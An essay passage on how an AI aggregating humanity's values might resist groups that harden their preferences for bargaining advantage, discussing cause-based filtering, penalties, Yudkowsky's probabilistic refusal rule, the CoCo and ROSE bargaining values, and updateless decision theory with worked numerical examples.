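Filtering by cause has no such problem with birthdays, and it leaves honest changes of heart alone, but it is hard to say which causes count. When asked how far back a scheme should look, a participant in *CEV-inspired models* answered that it should look as far back as it takes to understand how a person's present values depend on how the expected benefit depended on those values. The participant admitted that this left unclear whose benefit is meant and who is doing the expecting.

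A filter that looked only for self-interest would miss a vegan who hardened her values to get animals a better deal, with no benefit to herself. Followers may never think about the bargain, because their leader did the calculating and then preached the doctrine on other grounds. To detect this, the AI has to reconstruct the reasoning of a leader who may have died decades earlier. The scheme may also spread values without anyone calculating. If it makes uncompromising movements look like future winners, they may attract more donations and recruits than tolerant ones, and their members will then hold those values because of the scheme, even though none of them adopted the values for that reason.

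Values are harder still to handle when the scheme is only one of their causes. Suppose 60 of every 100 children raised in a creed would normally keep it, and parents who hope for a better bargain raise this to 90 with stricter schooling. A third of the 90 believers then owe their belief to the scheme. If the AI can replay each childhood without the scheme, it may be able to identify those 30. If it can't, the best it can do is count every believer at two-thirds of full weight. The creed then gets a weight of 60, as it would have without the scheme, but the 60 people who would have believed anyway each lose a third of their say.

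A person's current motive also does not settle whether a value is strategic. A man who joined a monastery to win a bigger share may have come to love the life and forgotten why he joined. By the participants' definition his devotion is still strategic, so the AI would represent him using the values he held before he joined. It is an open question whether idealised reflection would remove such values by itself.

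One contributor to the thread suggested leaving the definition to the extrapolation itself. A first, rough version of humanity's extrapolated volition would answer questions about the next version, including how it should deal with people who modify their own preferences to game the system, and each later version would do the same for its successor. The contributor also saw that this process might settle on any of several stable answers, with cultures and interest groups each pushing for the one that suited them best. The first version would also include the members of any movement that had already hardened their values.

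### Imagining a different announcement

The counterfactual-announcement rule avoids judging motives, but it requires the AI to imagine having announced a rule, and there are fewer rules to choose from than it seems. Bahel and Sprumont (2017) studied rules for choosing when people disagree about the likelihood of future events as well as about what they want. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting either, and the result is efficient however events turn out, the rule must pick some person's favourite outcome in every state of the world. Which person can depend on people's beliefs. The AI would therefore have to imagine that people expected something close to random dictatorship.

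People would also have to understand what they had heard. In the 2011 thread, Armstrong said that nobody has an incentive to lie under such a draw. A participant replied that they still seemed to have one, because they could guess the others' favourites and overshoot in the opposite direction to balance them out. That would work under a rule that averages people's favourites, but not under one that draws lots. If a reader of that discussion could confuse the two, so could a large part of an imaginary humanity, whose values would then include floors and exaggerations adopted by mistake.

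Random dictatorship also rewards recruitment. A movement with 10 of 100 people has a 10% chance of winning the draw and would have a 20% chance if it converted ten more. Parents would have the same reason as before to pass on their creed. So people in the imaginary history would still hold some values because of a different scheme. The AI could instead imagine that nobody had thought of such a scheme, which removes this distortion but makes the imaginary history differ more from the real one.

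The further back the two histories divide, the less the question has a definite answer. If they divide in 2004, couples meet at different times or conceive a day later, and different children are born. A 15-year-old alive today would probably not exist in the other history, so she would have no values there. For older people, the answer may depend on trivial details. Suppose the AI simulates a thousand versions of the other history, and a woman ends up tolerant in 700 of them and devoted to an uncompromising creed in 300. The AI could give 70% of her weight to a tolerant delegate and 30% to a devout one. That is a reasonable way to treat uncertainty, but here no further information would show which delegate is right.

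Using anything other than present values can also leave everyone worse off than necessary. Suppose A preferred coastline and B preferred farmland in the history that the AI uses, but their actual preferences are now reversed. The AI gives each what it no longer wants. If the AI lets them swap afterwards, a group with an adopted floor could hold out for a larger share of the gains from the swap. If those gains are worth 20 units, as in the earlier example of equal shares with trade, the group could get at most 10 units more than an even split would give it.

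### Whether people are owed what they trained themselves to want

Even an AI that traced the origin of every value perfectly would need to justify ignoring something a person now sincerely wants. Philosophers have studied the similar question of whether a society that aims at equality should pay for expensive tastes.

In the first part of his 1981 essay *What Is Equality?*, Ronald Dworkin imagines a society that has made everyone equally well off. Louis then deliberately cultivates refined tastes, such as plovers' eggs and old claret, and needs more money than others to be as satisfied as before. His new tastes are real, and he may well think his life better for them. Dworkin argues that Louis could fairly keep his share and his old tastes, or keep his share and pursue the new ones with less enjoyment, but that it would be unfair to make other people pay so that he can have the new tastes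 without any loss. B's members are in Louis's position when they adopt a floor of 80 and then ask A to give up 40 units to meet it.

G. A. Cohen replied in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that compensation for an expensive taste should depend on whether the person can be held responsible for it. His example is Paul, who loves photography, which is expensive, and can't help hating fishing, which is cheap. Cohen thinks Paul has a claim to a subsidy because he is worse off through bad luck. Dworkin would leave Paul with an equal share, unless Paul regarded his love of photography as an affliction he would rather be without. Cohen agrees with Dworkin that society owes no subsidy to someone like Louis, who could have done otherwise.

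Both philosophers' principles extend to floors, although neither was writing about bargains. The table is based on the assumptions that the adults could have chosen differently, and that the grown children could not have avoided their floor and cannot get rid of it now.

| Who has the floor | Filtering by cause | Dworkin | Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult who adopted it to win more | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
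| An adult who chose a strict creed for its own sake | Honour | Ignore | Ignore |
| A grown child whose parents instilled it to win more | Ignore | Ignore | Honour |
| A grown child whose parents instilled it out of conviction | Honour | Ignore | Honour |

All three agree on the strategic adult, the case the defence exists for, but they differ on the child whose parents were strategic. The parents were wrong to create the desire, but thwarting it is still bad for the child. Deducting the child's extra units from the parents' share does not help. If the family's total stays at 50 units, the child's floor of 80 remains unmet, and if the total rises enough to meet it, the parents have got what they wanted. A designer who wants to deter parents therefore has to let the child bear the loss.

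### Why ignoring adopted values is not enough

Under the scheme so far, a person whose adopted values the AI detects gets what they would have got without them, so they have no reason not to try. If B adopts a floor of 80, B gains 40 units when the AI misses it and loses nothing when the AI catches it. Even if the AI catches it 80% of the time, B expects to gain 8 units.

Imperfect detection can even make adoption more attractive, because it reduces the risk that two groups with adopted values both end up with nothing. A commenter on *In the Pareto world, liars prosper* recalled a similar risk in methods for dividing a cake, where a liar who misjudges the other players can end up worse off than an honest person. In the earlier game, each group may adopt a floor of 60. If the AI independently detects each adopted floor with probability 0.8 and treats its holder as flexible, B can expect the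 following number of units.

| | A stays flexible | A adopts a floor of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| B stays flexible | 50 | 44 |
| B adopts a floor of 60 | 56 | 48 |

Each group does better by hardening, whatever the other does. Without the filter, the game was Chicken, and each group hardened with probability 0.6. With it, both harden for certain, as they would at any detection rate above 40% and below 100%. Judged by their original values, the groups do better with the filter, getting 48 units each instead of 32. But the filter has turned both groups into fanatics, who usually receive 50 units each, a share that is worthless by their new values.

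To deter adoption, the AI has to take something away from those it catches. If the detection rate is *d* and the penalty is *P* units, adopting a floor of 80 stops paying when 40(1 − *d*) is less than *dP*, which means

*P* > 40(1 − *d*)/*d*.

If the AI detects 80% of adopters, the penalty must exceed 10 units, leaving a caught group with less than 40. The penalty must exceed 40 units at 50% detection, but need only be a little over 2 at 95%. B has only 50 units to lose, so no penalty is large enough if the AI catches fewer than four adopters in nine. The burden of conversion also deters adoption. If becoming a fanatic is as bad for the convert as losing 8 units, 80% detection is enough with no penalty. Parents and leaders bear little of that burden. They also escape the penalty unless it reduces what they hoped to win, which again means reducing the share of their children and followers.

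Some of the people the AI flags will be sincere. A group with a sincere floor of 80 would get 90 units if the AI honoured it. If the AI wrongly flags the group, the group gets 50 units minus the penalty. With the smallest penalty that deters, its total loss is 40/*d* units. If the chance of such a mistake is *e*, the average loss to a sincere group is 40*e*/*d*.

The formula implies that the AI should be cautious about accusing groups. Suppose it can catch 80% of strategic adopters only by also flagging 12% of sincere holdouts. Sincere groups then lose 6 units on average. If it flags only the clearest cases, catching half of the adopters and 2% of the sincere, it needs a penalty of 40, but sincere groups lose only 1.6 units on average. Economists have made the same argument for rare, heavy fines since Gary Becker did in 1968. The losses are very uneven, though, because the 2% who are wrongly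 flagged are left with 10 units each.

Counting units also understates the harm to people with moderate convictions. For a group with a floor of 80, a share of 50 is already worthless, so losing another 10 units makes no difference. A group with a sincere floor of 45 would get 72.5 units if the AI honoured it. If the group is wrongly flagged, it gets 50 before any penalty, which is still worth something to it. The penalty for a floor of 45 can be smaller, since the floor adds only 22.5 units, but at 80% detection it must still exceed 5.6. That leaves the group with 44.4 units, just below its floor, so its share becomes worthless to it.

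If the penalty deterred everyone from adopting a floor for advantage, everyone the AI flagged would be a sincere holdout. Suppose that 1% of eight billion people are sincere holdouts and the AI wrongly flags 2% of them. It would then penalise 1.6 million sincere people. By the time the AI reads anyone's values, the threat has already deterred whoever it will deter, so carrying it out would only do harm. People deciding whether to raise their children with intransigent values can foresee this, so they have reason to doubt that the AI would impose the penalty.

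## Refuse to reward stubborn demands

A penalty for strategic adoption works only if the AI can tell who adopted their values for advantage. Another defence works regardless of where a demand came from. The AI commits in advance to responding to any demand for more than a fair share in a way that leaves the group slightly worse off than the fair share would have. A group then gains nothing by adopting a floor, even if nobody can detect that it did so.

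### Agreeing to an unfair division some of the time

The idea comes from a puzzle in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), in which two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each program gets 12 if both cooperate throughout and 8 if both defect throughout. If one program would cooperate in only three rounds and insisted that the other cooperate in all four, it would get 14 and the other 9.

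Yudkowsky thought it obvious that the second program should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because other programs would never offer anything better to one that accepts. But he thought it could safely accept a deal that gave it 10 and its opponent 11. The fair deal would have given them 12 each, so the opponent gains nothing from its demand, and both still do better than 8. His principle was to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one.

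A commenter suggested accepting stubborn demands only some of the time, at random. If the opponent thinks it should get 13 to the other player's 11, the other player can agree with 80% probability and otherwise defect throughout. The opponent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, exactly what it would have gotten by dealing fairly.

Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) gives a version with a small margin. It is set in the ultimatum game, with $10 to split and nothing for either player if the responder refuses. If the responder thinks $5 is fair and receives a lower offer of *q*, it accepts with probability

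(5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

The responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer gets just under $5 on average and the responder about $3.30. The exponent of 1.01 keeps the proposer's average below the $5 from a fair offer. With an exponent of 1, every low offer would also yield $5 on average, and the proposer would have no reason to prefer the fair one. A responder who refused every offer below $5 would also avoid exploitation, but two honest people whose estimates of the fair split differed by a cent would both get nothing. In a fictional version quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, Yudkowsky adds that an unfair offer may be an honest mistake, which is another reason not to destroy everything the proposer hoped for.

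In the example of 100 units, suppose the fair share is 50 and B, with its floor of 80, demands the 90 units that the Nash solution would give it. The AI agrees with a probability just under 50/90, or about 0.556, and otherwise both groups get nothing. B then expects just under 50 units. A expects about 5.6, compared with the 10 it would get if the AI always agreed. The table ignores the small margin below 50/90.

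| B demands | Chance that the AI agrees | A expects | A would get by giving in | Units lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33.3 | 40 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 71% | 21.4 | 30 | 28.6 |
| 80 | 63% | 12.5 | 20 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 56% | 5.6 | 10 | 44.4 |

Under this rule, the groups no longer face a game of Chicken. In the earlier case, each group may adopt a floor of 60, and a group that adopts it alone demands the 80 units it would get from the Nash solution.

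| | A stays flexible | A adopts a floor of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| B stays flexible | A 50, B 50 | A just under 50, B 12.5 |
| B adopts a floor of 60 | A 12.5, B just under 50 | A 0, B 0 |

Each group now does better by staying flexible, whatever the other does. Without the rule, each hardened with probability 0.6, and with an imperfect filter for adopted values, both hardened for certain. But with Yudkowsky's exponent, B loses only about 0.2 units by adopting the floor, and a leader might accept that loss to gain more devoted followers. If B demanded 90 units, an exponent of 1.5 would cut its expected share to 37, but it would also cut A's to about 4.

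### How harsh the rule should be

People playing the ultimatum game refuse offers more often than the formula requires. Yudkowsky reports that responders accept 96% of $5 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers, so a proposer expects $4.80, $3.15 and $1.80 respectively. He suggests that this harshness may make sense when responders vary. Suppose most responders accept 70% of $3 offers, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90, slightly less than the $5 from an even split that is always accepted. If more than one responder in 14 is lenient enough to accept 90% of such offers, proposers who can't tell the two types apart do better by offering everyone $3.

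The same thing would happen in a value bargain if each group's delegate chose its own response. A group of pacifists might tell its delegate to give in, and other groups could then gain on average by setting floors, even without knowing which opponent they would face. Applying one rule on behalf of every group prevents this, but the AI then has to refuse for the pacifists against their wishes.

Responders also accept $2 far more often if they know that the experimenter forbade any higher offer, so they seem to react to the proposer's choice as well as to the amount. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction. If a responder is a robot built to reject anything below $9, the proposer should offer $9 with a probability of at most 55%, because giving in every time would encourage people to build such robots. But a farmer should not reject a harvest as an unfair amount of grain, because nobody set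 that amount in the hope that the farmer would accept it.

Sincere holdouts did not adopt their terms in response to the AI's policy, so refusing them deters nobody. But from outside they look the same as people who adopted stubborn values strategically. To exempt them, the AI would have to trace the origin of their values, with all the difficulties that involves. The simple rule of refusing stubborn demands therefore refuses both groups equally often. It also requires an AI that will still refuse when giving in would be better for everyone present.

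### The list of descending offers

The 2013 essay describes a second way to apply the principle, using a list of deals instead of a lottery. One side starts from the deal it considers fair, say (100, 100) with its own payoff first, and then lists deals that are worse for both, such as (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each step lowers its own payoff by 2 and the other side's by 1. It stops when the deals become too lopsided, and if nothing on the list is acceptable, both fall back on the no-agreement outcome. The other side makes its own list from its own idea of fairness, and they look for a deal that both lists allow.

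Suppose A thinks a 50–50 split of 100 units is fair, while B sincerely thinks it should get 60. A's list allows B at most 50 units, less 1 unit for every 2 that A falls short of 50. B's list allows A at most 40 units, less 1 unit for every 2 that B falls short of 60. The best deal that both lists allow gives A 30 and B 40, and wastes the other 30. If B had shared A's view, each would have got 50, so B's view of fairness leaves B 10 units worse off and A 20 units worse off.

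A would gain 5 units by moving its starting point halfway towards B's, to 45–55, because the lists would meet at 35 for A and 50 for B. But B would then lose nothing by claiming 60, and if A moved any further, B would gain from the claim and have reason to claim more. This is why Yudkowsky insisted that nobody should fit their list to the opponent in a way that rewards skewed ideas of fairness. A must write its list before it knows what B thinks, or at least write the list it would have written without knowing.

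Two sincere parties can both lose heavily this way. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which turns the principle into a formal procedure, gives an example based on another prisoner's dilemma. Full cooperation is worth 1 to each player, but each believes that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each therefore caps the other's payoff at 0.8, minus a tenth of the amount by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. They can then get at most about 0.77 each, which is less than the 0.8 each was willing to let the other have.

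The procedure works for any number of players. Each player names the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, and the procedure picks an efficient outcome that everyone has named. Such an outcome provably exists if, roughly, every player always has some reply to the others' actions in which it does not feel exploited. In a value bargain, the AI does all the acting, so the no-agreement outcome would have to serve as that reply.

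Descending offers are useful when people disagree about fairness but still value whatever they receive. They do little for people with floors. A list that starts at 50–50 and gets worse for both sides never offers B more than 50 units, so if B has a floor of 80, it refuses every deal and both groups get nothing. The lottery at least gives B a 56% chance of a share it would accept.

### What counts as fair, and worse off by whose values

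Both versions take the fair division as given. Yudkowsky called it "magical" and left the definition for later, since people's utilities have no natural common unit. If the AI calculated the fair division by applying the Nash solution to people's present values, B's floor of 80 would make 90 B's fair share, and the AI would agree to B's demand every time. The fair share must depend on something that newly adopted values cannot change, such as equal shares, a rule that a reasoner chose behind the veil, or the values people held on the cut-off date. The response rule therefore has the weaknesses of whichever standard the designer picks.

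The AI also needs to measure B's loss on B's original scale. If B now counts any share below 80 as worthless, it prefers even a small chance of 90 to the fair share of 50. On that scale, the AI could make the demand unprofitable only by refusing every time. Measured in units, a 55% chance of 90 is slightly worse than a certain 50, which is how B's members saw it before they converted. This measurement is wrong for anyone who already cared mainly about large shares. A leader who wants control of a region and sees little point in half of it would have preferred the 55% chance of 90 from the start.

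How often the AI can agree also depends on what the stubborn side loses when bargaining fails. If B gets *n* units without a deal, the fair share is *F* and B demands *D*, the AI has to agree with a probability below

(*F* − *n*)/(*D* − *n*).

In the earlier example of equal shares with trade, each group keeps 50 units if bargaining fails, and trade raises the total from 100 to 120. The fair share is 60. With a floor of 65, B demands 67.5, so the AI agrees with a probability just under 10/17.5, or 0.571. B then expects just under 60, and A expects 51.4. A loses less than 9 units to B's stubbornness, compared with 44 when failure leaves both sides with nothing.

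Under the random draw, however, B expects 50 units without a deal, which is already its fair share, so the formula gives a probability of zero. If B's members come to hate A and demand 75 units for not hurting A, the AI must always refuse, and A faces the draw. If losing the draw would hurt A as much as losing 100 units, A's expected payoff is zero. Refusal deters only people who would lose something by it, so a designer who relies on it should first choose a no-agreement outcome that is bad for the demander and bearable for everyone else.

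### Paying people for the power to harm

Some demands rest on the power to hurt others instead of a refusal to compromise. The 2013 principle also rules out giving in to these. But refusing hurts both sides, and theorists have looked for a standard of fairness that gives no weight to threats. One well-known standard in game theory does give weight to them.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe two hot-dog vendors who can each sell at a beach with 200 customers a day or an airport with 80. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and Vendor 2 earns $1, and they split the customers evenly if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They could earn $680 between them if Vendor 1 took the beach and Vendor 2 the airport.

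The CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value divides each possible result into two parts. The cooperative part is the average of the two payoffs, which both vendors want to raise. The competitive part is half the difference between the payoffs, so one vendor's gain is the other's loss. Each vendor's value is the highest average available, adjusted by the result of the competitive part when both play it as well as they can.

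The vendors' highest average payoff is 680/2 = $340. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where half the difference between their payoffs is (300 − 100)/2 = $100. So Vendor 1 should end up with 340 + 100 = $440 and Vendor 2 with 340 − 100 = $240. Vendor 2 earns $80 at the airport, so Vendor 1 pays him another $160.

Kalai and Kalai show that the earlier solutions for such games, including Nash's later theory in which each side picks a threat before bargaining, all give this answer when players can pay each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) expect players to maximise their joint payoff and divide it according to their "threat powers", and they present such values as a tool for studying payments that people make in response to threats. This may be a sound way to predict a negotiation, but if an AI followed it as a rule, people would know in advance that they could gain more by being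 able to do harm.

Diffractor, an online writer on bargaining theory, worked through the consequences in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022). A player who gains an option that they don't care about, but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for leaving it unused. Suppose Vendor 2 acquires a button that would cost Vendor 1 $1,000 if pressed. The competitive part falls to 100 − 500 = −400, so Vendor 1 ends up with 340 − 400 = −$60 and Vendor 2 with $740, even though nobody presses the button.

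Diffractor traced the problem to one of the conditions that together determine the CoCo value, under which an extra option can never leave a player worse off. Kalai and Kalai had defended this condition by arguing that an arbiter should reward people for revealing more options, since these may raise the total payoff. But it can be reasonable for an extra option to leave a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose car has never had a steering wheel can't swerve, so the other driver has to. If someone fits a wheel to his car, the other driver can fairly ask him to swerve some of the time.

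Diffractor's first repair was to require that each side's fallback be its own best reply to the other's. If pressing the button cost Vendor 2 even a cent, he would not press it once talks had failed, so the threat could not affect the division. There are often many such pairs of fallbacks, and Diffractor found no principled way to choose between them. A commenter raised an objection that matters more here, which is that this rule gives people a reason to change their preferences before the bargaining starts. If Vendor 2 comes to enjoy pressing the button, pressing it becomes his best reply, and the threat can affect the division again.

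### The ROSE value

Diffractor's next proposal was the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, which averages the results of two versions of the game, with a different player moving first in each. The first player commits to an action and gives the other just enough to respond in the way that maximizes the total payoff. The second player then suggests the best overall plan, guarantees the first player the amount already secured, and keeps the rest.

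For the vendors, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Vendor 1 moves first and goes to the beach. Vendor 2 could earn $100 there and only $80 at the airport, so Vendor 1 pays him $20 to take the airport. Vendor 1 ends up with $580 and Vendor 2 with $100.
2. Vendor 2 moves first and goes to the beach. Vendor 1 could earn $300 there and only $240 at the airport, so Vendor 2 pays her $60 to take the airport and keeps $140 of his $200. Vendor 1 then suggests swapping places, which raises the total to $680. Vendor 2 still gets his $140, and she gets $540.
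3. The average gives Vendor 1 $560 and Vendor 2 $120.

The button does not change how much Vendor 2 can extract. If he moves first and presses it, he takes $1,000 off both the total and what Vendor 1 could earn by ignoring him. Diffractor proved that the ROSE value never changes when players gain the power to destroy one another's payoffs unconditionally. The next table shows both values for the vendors under different threats, with Vendor 1's payoff first.

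| What Vendor 2 can do | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |
| Cost Vendor 1 $1,000 | −$60, $740 | $560, $120 |
| Cost Vendor 1 $1,000 only if she sells at the beach | $360, $320 | $530, $150 |
| Cost Vendor 1 $1,000, which he has come to enjoy as much as earning $50 | −$85, $765 | $510, $170 |

The third row shows the weakness that Diffractor acknowledged. A threat that depends on what the victim does can still benefit whoever makes it, because it worsens the victim's alternatives without reducing what the two could earn together. When Vendor 2 moves first, he can now frighten Vendor 1 away from the beach and secure $200 instead of $140. The reward is small and doesn't grow with the harm, so threatening $1 million of harm would earn him the same $30.

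The last row is worse for a value bargain. By learning to enjoy hurting Vendor 1, Vendor 2 raises his ROSE value by $50, the full amount of his new enjoyment. His gain depends on how strongly he wants to inflict the harm, not on how large the harm is, and a movement can cultivate that desire. This is still far less dangerous than the random draw, under which one hateful group's share grew with how much its victims stood to suffer.

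The ROSE value does not protect against floors. When the parties have to agree on a division, it starts from the most each could take without driving the other to walk away. If B prefers no deal to getting fewer than 80 units, A can take at most 20 and B can take all 100. The ROSE division is the midpoint, 10 for A and 90 for B, which is also the Nash solution. The method takes B's readiness to walk away as given, and that readiness is real once B's members have converted.

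ROSE has other gaps. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, so the parties would have to bargain again over which to use. Diffractor expects repeated rounds to leave less and less in dispute but has not proved it. With more than two players, a first attempt to extend ROSE could give a player less than they could have secured alone. A second attempt fixed this by averaging over every possible order of play, but there is no proof yet that a solution always exists when the players cannot pay each other. For two players with many options each, Diffractor proved that ROSE is the only rule that meets a certain set of conditions, but was not entirely satisfied with the proof because the conditions are far from obvious.

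The rule can also seem unfair to people who pose no threat. One reader imagined a baker with a loaf he will otherwise throw away. Under the ROSE value, the customer gets it for a cent because the baker has no better use for it, and he can't recover what he spent on flour unless he strikes a deal before he bakes. Similarly, a group that gives up little by cooperating would get little in return, however much the others gained.

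### Who pays for a refusal

With CoCo or ROSE, the AI still needs to refuse stubborn demands, so designers have to consider how refusal affects people who demanded nothing. In the 100-unit example, the lottery leaves A worse off than if the AI had given in to B.

If the rule deterred everyone, this loss would never occur, but sincere holdouts do not respond to deterrence. In the earlier case, two groups each have a 10% chance of sincerely holding a floor of 80, and a holdout values 90 units as much as anyone else would. If neither group adopts a floor for advantage, the response rule is worth 45.5 units to each on average, compared with 45 if all floors are ignored. The lottery gives holdouts a real chance of getting what they need, but almost all of that benefit comes at the expense of the flexible groups they bargain with.

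Refusing a demand can also hurt people who didn't make it. A parliament of billions strikes one bargain, and if the AI threw out the whole agreement whenever it refused one demand, ten groups whose demands each had a 90% chance of success would leave everyone with only a 35% chance of any agreement. A single person who demanded twice their fair share could prevent an agreement half the time. The AI therefore has to limit each refusal to the people who made the demand.

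In the discussion of the 2013 essay, Armstrong proposed wasting less by giving each side what the other side thinks it deserves. If A thinks 50–50 is fair and B thinks B should have 60, B gets 50 and A gets 40. B's claim no longer affects B's own share, so B neither gains nor loses by exaggerating. Another participant objected that anyone even slightly malicious would then make extreme claims just to reduce the other side's share. If B claims 90, A gets 10 and 40 units are wasted. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because any exaggeration leaves the exaggerator at least slightly worse off.

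Another commenter suggested giving the wasted units to a third party. That works between two traders in a busy market, if the third party can't bribe one of them to be difficult. As the commenter recognised, it fails when everyone has to make a deal together. A bargain over the whole future has no outsiders to receive the units, except perhaps people who have not been born.

All these schemes assume that bargainers can only accept or refuse a demand, so refusing hurts both sides. An AI that controls the resources can instead leave A's share alone and take the whole loss out of B's.

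| If B demands 90, the AI | A expects | B expects | Chance that B gets at least 80 | Units lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives in | 10 | 90 | 100% | 0 |
| agrees 56% of the time, and otherwise gives both nothing | 5.6 | 50 | 56% | 44.4 |
| gives each side what the other thinks it deserves | 10 | 50 | 0% | 40 |
| gives each side 50 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| agrees 56% of the time, and otherwise gives A everything | 50 | 50 | 56% | 0 |

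The rule in the last row removes the gain from adopting a floor, wastes nothing, and gives sincere holdouts the same chance as Yudkowsky's lottery does. A small margin against B would again make adopting the floor a slight loss. If both groups are holdouts, the AI can toss a coin for all 100 units. In the case with a 10% chance of sincere floors, every group then expects 50 units, the most the example allows.

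A still bears the risk. If A is cautious, it values a gamble between 10 units and 100 less than a certain 50. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, for example, the gamble is worth about 38 units to A, so B's floor leaves A about 12 units worse off. The AI could avoid this by letting holdouts gamble only with one another. If four equal groups share 200 units and two of them have floors of 80, the flexible groups can take 50 each, and the other two can toss a coin for the remaining 100. This requires at least two groups of holdouts, and they must want things that one can enjoy without the other.

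Penalizing only one side also requires deciding which side is being stubborn. When A thinks 50–50 is fair and B thinks 60–40 is, each thinks the other's demand is unfair. An AI that trusts its own standard of fairness enough to blame B could apply that standard directly. The descending lists don't require this judgment, so honest people who disagree can still reach some sort of deal, but both sides get less because of the disagreement.

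Finally, refusing to reward stubborn demands works only if the group making them can't block the whole arrangement. A group that would rather see a holy site stand empty than share it may think losing the site to a rival creed is worse than having no AI. If its members have an army, or a vote on whether the project goes ahead, they can block the arrangement before the AI has any resources to divide, and that would hurt everyone.

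## Have the AI choose its policy as if it did not yet know anyone's values

A policy of refusing stubborn demands works only if the AI still refuses a group that has already become intransigent, even when giving in would be better for everyone. An AI that compares only the outcomes still open to it will give in, and people who foresee this will become intransigent. The remedy is for the AI to decide in advance how it will respond to every possible set of values, or to reason as if it had.

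### Deciding before looking

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best in advance but not when the time comes to carry it out. Decision theorists often illustrate the problem with counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, a reliable predictor of people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying gains you nothing, yet before the toss you would want to be someone who pays. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that the two most common theories of rational choice both recommend refusing once Omega asks, though they would have recommended agreeing in advance.

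The programmer Wei Dai proposed a solution in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He treats an AI as code that takes everything the AI remembers and observes as input and returns an output. In choosing an output, the code should consider everything that would follow from returning it on that input. In the mugging, Omega's prediction depends on the same code, so what the AI does after heads also affects what happens after tails. An AI that starts with $100 ends up with either nothing or $10,100 if it pays, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. Most reasoners who saw heads would set the probability of tails to zero, which statisticians call updating. Dai's theory omits this step, so it became known as updateless decision theory.

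McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version. For every policy *f*, meaning a complete list of which output to return for which input, the AI calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*).

The sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world. *U*(*E*) is how good history *E* is, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the AI follows policy *f*. The AI finds the policy with the highest total before it looks at its input, then returns the output that policy prescribes for that input.

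In a value bargain, a policy specifies what the AI will do for each set of values people might turn out to have. An ordinary aggregation rule takes people's values as given. An updateless AI also considers how its policy changes the values people come to hold.

A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 essay by the AI safety researcher Martín Soto, pointed out that some theories avoid inconsistency in another way, by not letting an agent make any plan that it knows it will later abandon. The agent would never plan to pay Omega, so it would have no plan to break. In a value bargain, an AI like this would foresee that it would concede to stubborn groups. It would be honest and predictable, but everyone would know that groups could gain by hardening their values.

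### When refusing beats conceding

Suppose A is flexible, and the AI has two possible responses to a group B that has a floor of 80. It can concede, which gives A 10 units and B 90, or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. If groups expect the AI to concede, 40% of them harden. If they expect it to refuse, only 5% do, all of them sincere holdouts who would have had a floor anyway. Before anyone knows which kind of group B is, A can expect

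- 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34 units if the AI concedes
- 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 units if it refuses.

Refusing is the better policy, even though it leaves A with nothing instead of 10 against every group that has already hardened its values. An AI that updated on B's floor would compare only those two payoffs and concede every time.

A loses 40 units when a group hardens and the AI concedes, and 50 when the AI refuses. Refusing is therefore better for A only if it reduces the share of hardened groups by more than a fifth, here from 40% to below 32%. If 40% of groups harden whatever the AI does, refusing gives A 0.6 × 50 = 30 units, and the AI should concede.

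| Policy | Share of groups that harden | A expects |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 40% | 34 |
| Refuse, which deters everyone but sincere holdouts | 5% | 47.5 |
| Refuse, which deters a few | 32% | 34 |
| Refuse, which deters nobody | 40% | 30 |

The AI can also agree to B's demand only some of the time. If it agrees slightly less than 56% of the time, as under the acceptance-probability rule, B still gains nothing by hardening its values, and A gets about 5.6 units on average when B is a sincere holdout. A's overall expected payoff is then 47.8 units.

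Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, make a similar calculation for the game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who can predict her perfectly. She loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves while he drives straight. If she would swerve on seeing him drive straight, he drives straight. If she would drive straight regardless, he predicts this and swerves, and she loses nothing. But some drivers, whom they call "crazy", never swerve whatever she does. If the chance of meeting one is *p*, always driving straight loses her 10*p* on average, so it is better than swerving only if *p* is below 1/10.

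Sincere holdouts correspond to the crazy drivers, however good their reasons. No policy changes how many there are, so refusing them is worthwhile only because it deters others from hardening their values. Suppose a share *s* of groups are sincere holdouts and a further share *a* would harden their values for advantage. If *s* is less than 4*a*, A does better when the AI refuses. If *s* is greater than 4*a*, the AI gives the holdouts what they ask for. In the example, the AI refuses 5% of groups something they sincerely need because another 35% would otherwise have imitated them.

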